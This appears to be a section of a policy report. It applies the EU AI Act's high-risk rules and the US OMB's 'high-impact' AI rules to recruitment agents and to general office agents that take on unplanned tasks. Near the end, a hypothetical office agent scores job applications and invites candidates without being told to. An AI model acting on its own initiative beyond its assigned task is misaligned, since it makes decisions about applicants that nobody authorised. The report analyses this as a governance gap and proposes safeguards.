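Suppose an employer in Germany buys X0PA's platform in 2028. The table applies the Commission's draft guidelines to the platform's functions and to two routine functions that a recruitment platform might also have.

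| Function | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring and ranking candidates | High-risk | It evaluates how suitable people are for a job, which is also profiling |
| Assessing candidates in interviews | High-risk | The assessment influences who advances |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt if separate | A narrow procedural task that plays no part in the selection |
| Organising CVs in a searchable database | Exempt if separate | It arranges information without judging it |

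The case study doesn't describe exactly what the interview agents produce. They seem to assess candidates, since X0PA trains users to notice when an agent has missed something about a person's communication style or experience. An agent that only recorded answers and passed them on unchanged would be more likely to qualify for an exception.

X0PA could not avoid the high-risk class by splitting the ranking among several agents. The European Commission treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together or their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If one agent extracts job histories from CVs and another turns them into scores, both belong to the high-risk system, although extraction alone might be exempt. The scheduler keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable from the rest. ExxonMobil's reviewers likewise rated the data-repair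 agents as a whole.

Human approval does not change the class either. The Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a tool, very similar to X0PA's, that ranks candidates for recruiters who are free to override it. The Commission considers the tool high-risk because its rankings are still a primary input to the decision. The class depends on the system's purpose, which a person's involvement doesn't change. That involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or only improves work that a person has finished. Human oversight is one of the requirements for systems already classed as high-risk.

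The rule makes sense for rankings. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 30 highest-ranked applications, the agent has in effect rejected the other 370 people on its own, even though the recruiter approves the shortlist. She can reject a weak candidate whom the agent overrated, but she can't rescue a strong candidate in 212th place, because she never opens that application. X0PA warns its users that the agents may misinterpret unusual career paths, so somebody who spent six years caring for a parent could easily be ranked that low.

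The employer could measure this by having recruiters read 50 of the 370 applications, chosen at random and without their scores, and count how many they would have shortlisted. If they found five, the agent was probably missing about 37 good candidates in that round, though with a sample of 50 the true number could be roughly half or twice that. X0PA could run the same test before release and set the highest rate of missed candidates it would accept, which is the kind of threshold the Act's risk management rules require.

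The provider has to class the system before selling it, when it can't know how carefully its customers will read applications. An employer whose recruiters read every application therefore gets the same class as one whose recruiters read only the top ten, which may seem unfair. But the class only determines how much evidence and oversight the system needs and doesn't prohibit anything, and an employer with careful recruiters will find the oversight requirement easier to meet.

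X0PA can also use recruiters' feedback to refine the system. Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned the change and the original assessment covered it. X0PA would therefore have to specify in advance how far feedback may alter the rankings. This seems useful, because recruiters who keep overriding the agent out of prejudice could otherwise teach it the same prejudice.

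The Commission's reading could still change. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in mid-November. It also gave employers the same warning that a formal human decision may not keep a system out of the high-risk class.

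### "High-impact" AI in US agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in US federal agencies. Its current memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, April 2025), requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material or similarly significant effects. This category replaced two from the Biden administration, one for AI that affected people's rights and one for AI that affected safety.

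The AI Act places most of the work on the company that sells the system, whereas M-25-21 places it on the agency that uses it. Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, lists what the assessment covers:

- the intended purpose and expected benefit
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model
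- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- the cost, and a schedule for reassessment
- the findings of a reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The last two items make this record fuller than the one the EU requires for an exemption. The World Economic Forum's form requires a similar signature. But under the memorandum, the reviewer works for the agency that wants to use the system, and the organisation doing the testing sets the pass marks, as it does under the AI Act.

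Agencies must also train staff, provide human oversight and offer remedies or appeals to people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. They must stop or pause any high-impact use that doesn't comply, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Langevin notes that the Biden administration's rules went further in some respects by requiring plain-language public notice and letting people opt out of some AI decisions.

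Agencies can use high-impact AI without meeting all of these requirements in two ways. A pilot is exempt from the full set if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer approves and tracks it. People should be able to opt in or out of the pilot where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The second ground is broad enough that an office with a large backlog could argue that several months of testing would impede its work, although a faulty system there would also affect many people quickly.

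### Inventories and waivers

US agencies publish a list of their AI uses each year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in the latest combined inventory. Agencies classed 445 of these, about 12%, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had more high-impact uses than any other agency, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, so some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI are probably missing.

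No government-wide total of waivers appears to be public, although agencies must report their waivers to OMB and publish them with a justification. OMB requested them again in the latest round, in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). Langevin examined four agencies and found that the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any waivers. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington said they did not expect to grant any.

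An agency doesn't need a waiver for a system that it hasn't classed as high-impact, so even zero waivers would not show that every risky system had met the requirements. The rules presume that certain uses are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system is not. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 110 systems that agencies ruled out in this way, about one for every four of the 445 they classed as high-impact.

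Agencies had until April 2026 to make certain high-impact uses comply or stop using them. Around that time, several removed the high-impact label from some of their systems, FedScoop reports. They may have read the definition more carefully because of the deadline. NASA, for example, told FedScoop that it had identified three potentially high-impact uses and found on closer assessment that they did not meet the criteria. But agencies could also avoid compliance work by removing the label. If they published a reason for each change, outsiders could tell a better assessment from an attempt to avoid that work.

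Many agencies ruled a system out by saying that its output was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that this definition is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis when software informs a person who then decides. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

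Whether the rules cover a tool like X0PA's ranking depends on their wording. A federal agency that used a similar tool could argue that the recruiter's judgement was the principal basis for each hire and that the score was only one input. That argument would fail under the Commission's draft guidelines, where it is enough that the ranking appreciably influences the decision. Friedler's test would also cover the ranking, but it might cover the software that schedules the interviews too, so a government that adopted it would need exceptions for trivial tasks, similar to those in Article 6(3).

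### When an agent takes on a new task

Both schemes classify uses that somebody has described in advance. This works well for a product like X0PA's, which does one job. But users can ask a general office agent to do jobs that neither its maker nor its buyer had in mind when they classified it.

Suppose a company buys such an agent to manage calendars and summarise documents. A manager then gives it 200 job applications and asks for the best ten. The agent is now doing a task listed in Annex III, although its abilities have not changed.

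Under the AI Act, whether an agent is high-risk depends partly on how its provider describes it. If the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission will count those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose and treat it as high-risk. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent screening CVs.

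A customer that changes an agent's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the manager's company made a practice of ranking applicants this way, it would probably need to produce the technical documentation and the conformity assessment for a system it did not build. The original provider must share documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. In that case, the company would lack the information it needs to fulfil its duties, so in practice it would have to stop ranking applicants this way.

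That is a reasonable outcome if the employer knows what it has done. It is less satisfactory if the manager only asks the agent to "fill the vacancy", and the agent scores the applications and invites ten people without being told to. Nobody in the company chose to use AI for ranking, and the agent's record in the EU database, if it has one, would still describe a different use.

US agencies have the same problem on a larger scale. A White House official told FedScoop that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given 10,000 or more employees access to at least one major chatbot. Some agencies list such commercial products in a separate inventory. If an employee asks a chatbot whether a benefits claim looks genuine and follows its advice, the chatbot may become the principal basis for a decision that does not appear in any inventory.

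One possible remedy is to class agents by capability, as the AI laboratories do with their models. This would cover the office agent from the start, but an agent that can rank job applicants can also rank restaurants, and the evidence needed for the first task would be required unnecessarily for the second. The harm depends on what the agent is deciding and about whom, which is a good reason to keep classing agents by purpose.

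Another option is to hold providers responsible for uses they can foresee as well as those they intend. The EU already does this in places. For regulated products, an AI system can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. The new prohibition on sexual images also applies to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Extending this test to every use in Annex III would be expensive. Almost any general agent could foreseeably be used to rank people, so its provider would need evidence for recruitment, credit, education and the other listed uses.

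A cheaper approach is to limit the agent's access to what its stated purpose requires. An agent that manages calendars doesn't need the folder of job applications, and without access to it the agent can't rank applicants on its own initiative. An employee could still paste the applications in by hand, so the company would also need to check its logs for tasks outside the agreed purpose and reclassify the agent when it finds them. These checks would have to happen more often than a yearly inventory.

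The provider could also produce some of the evidence. If it claims that its agent is not for recruitment, it could give the agent several hundred requests to compare job applicants, some as vague as the manager's, and publish how often the agent makes the comparison.
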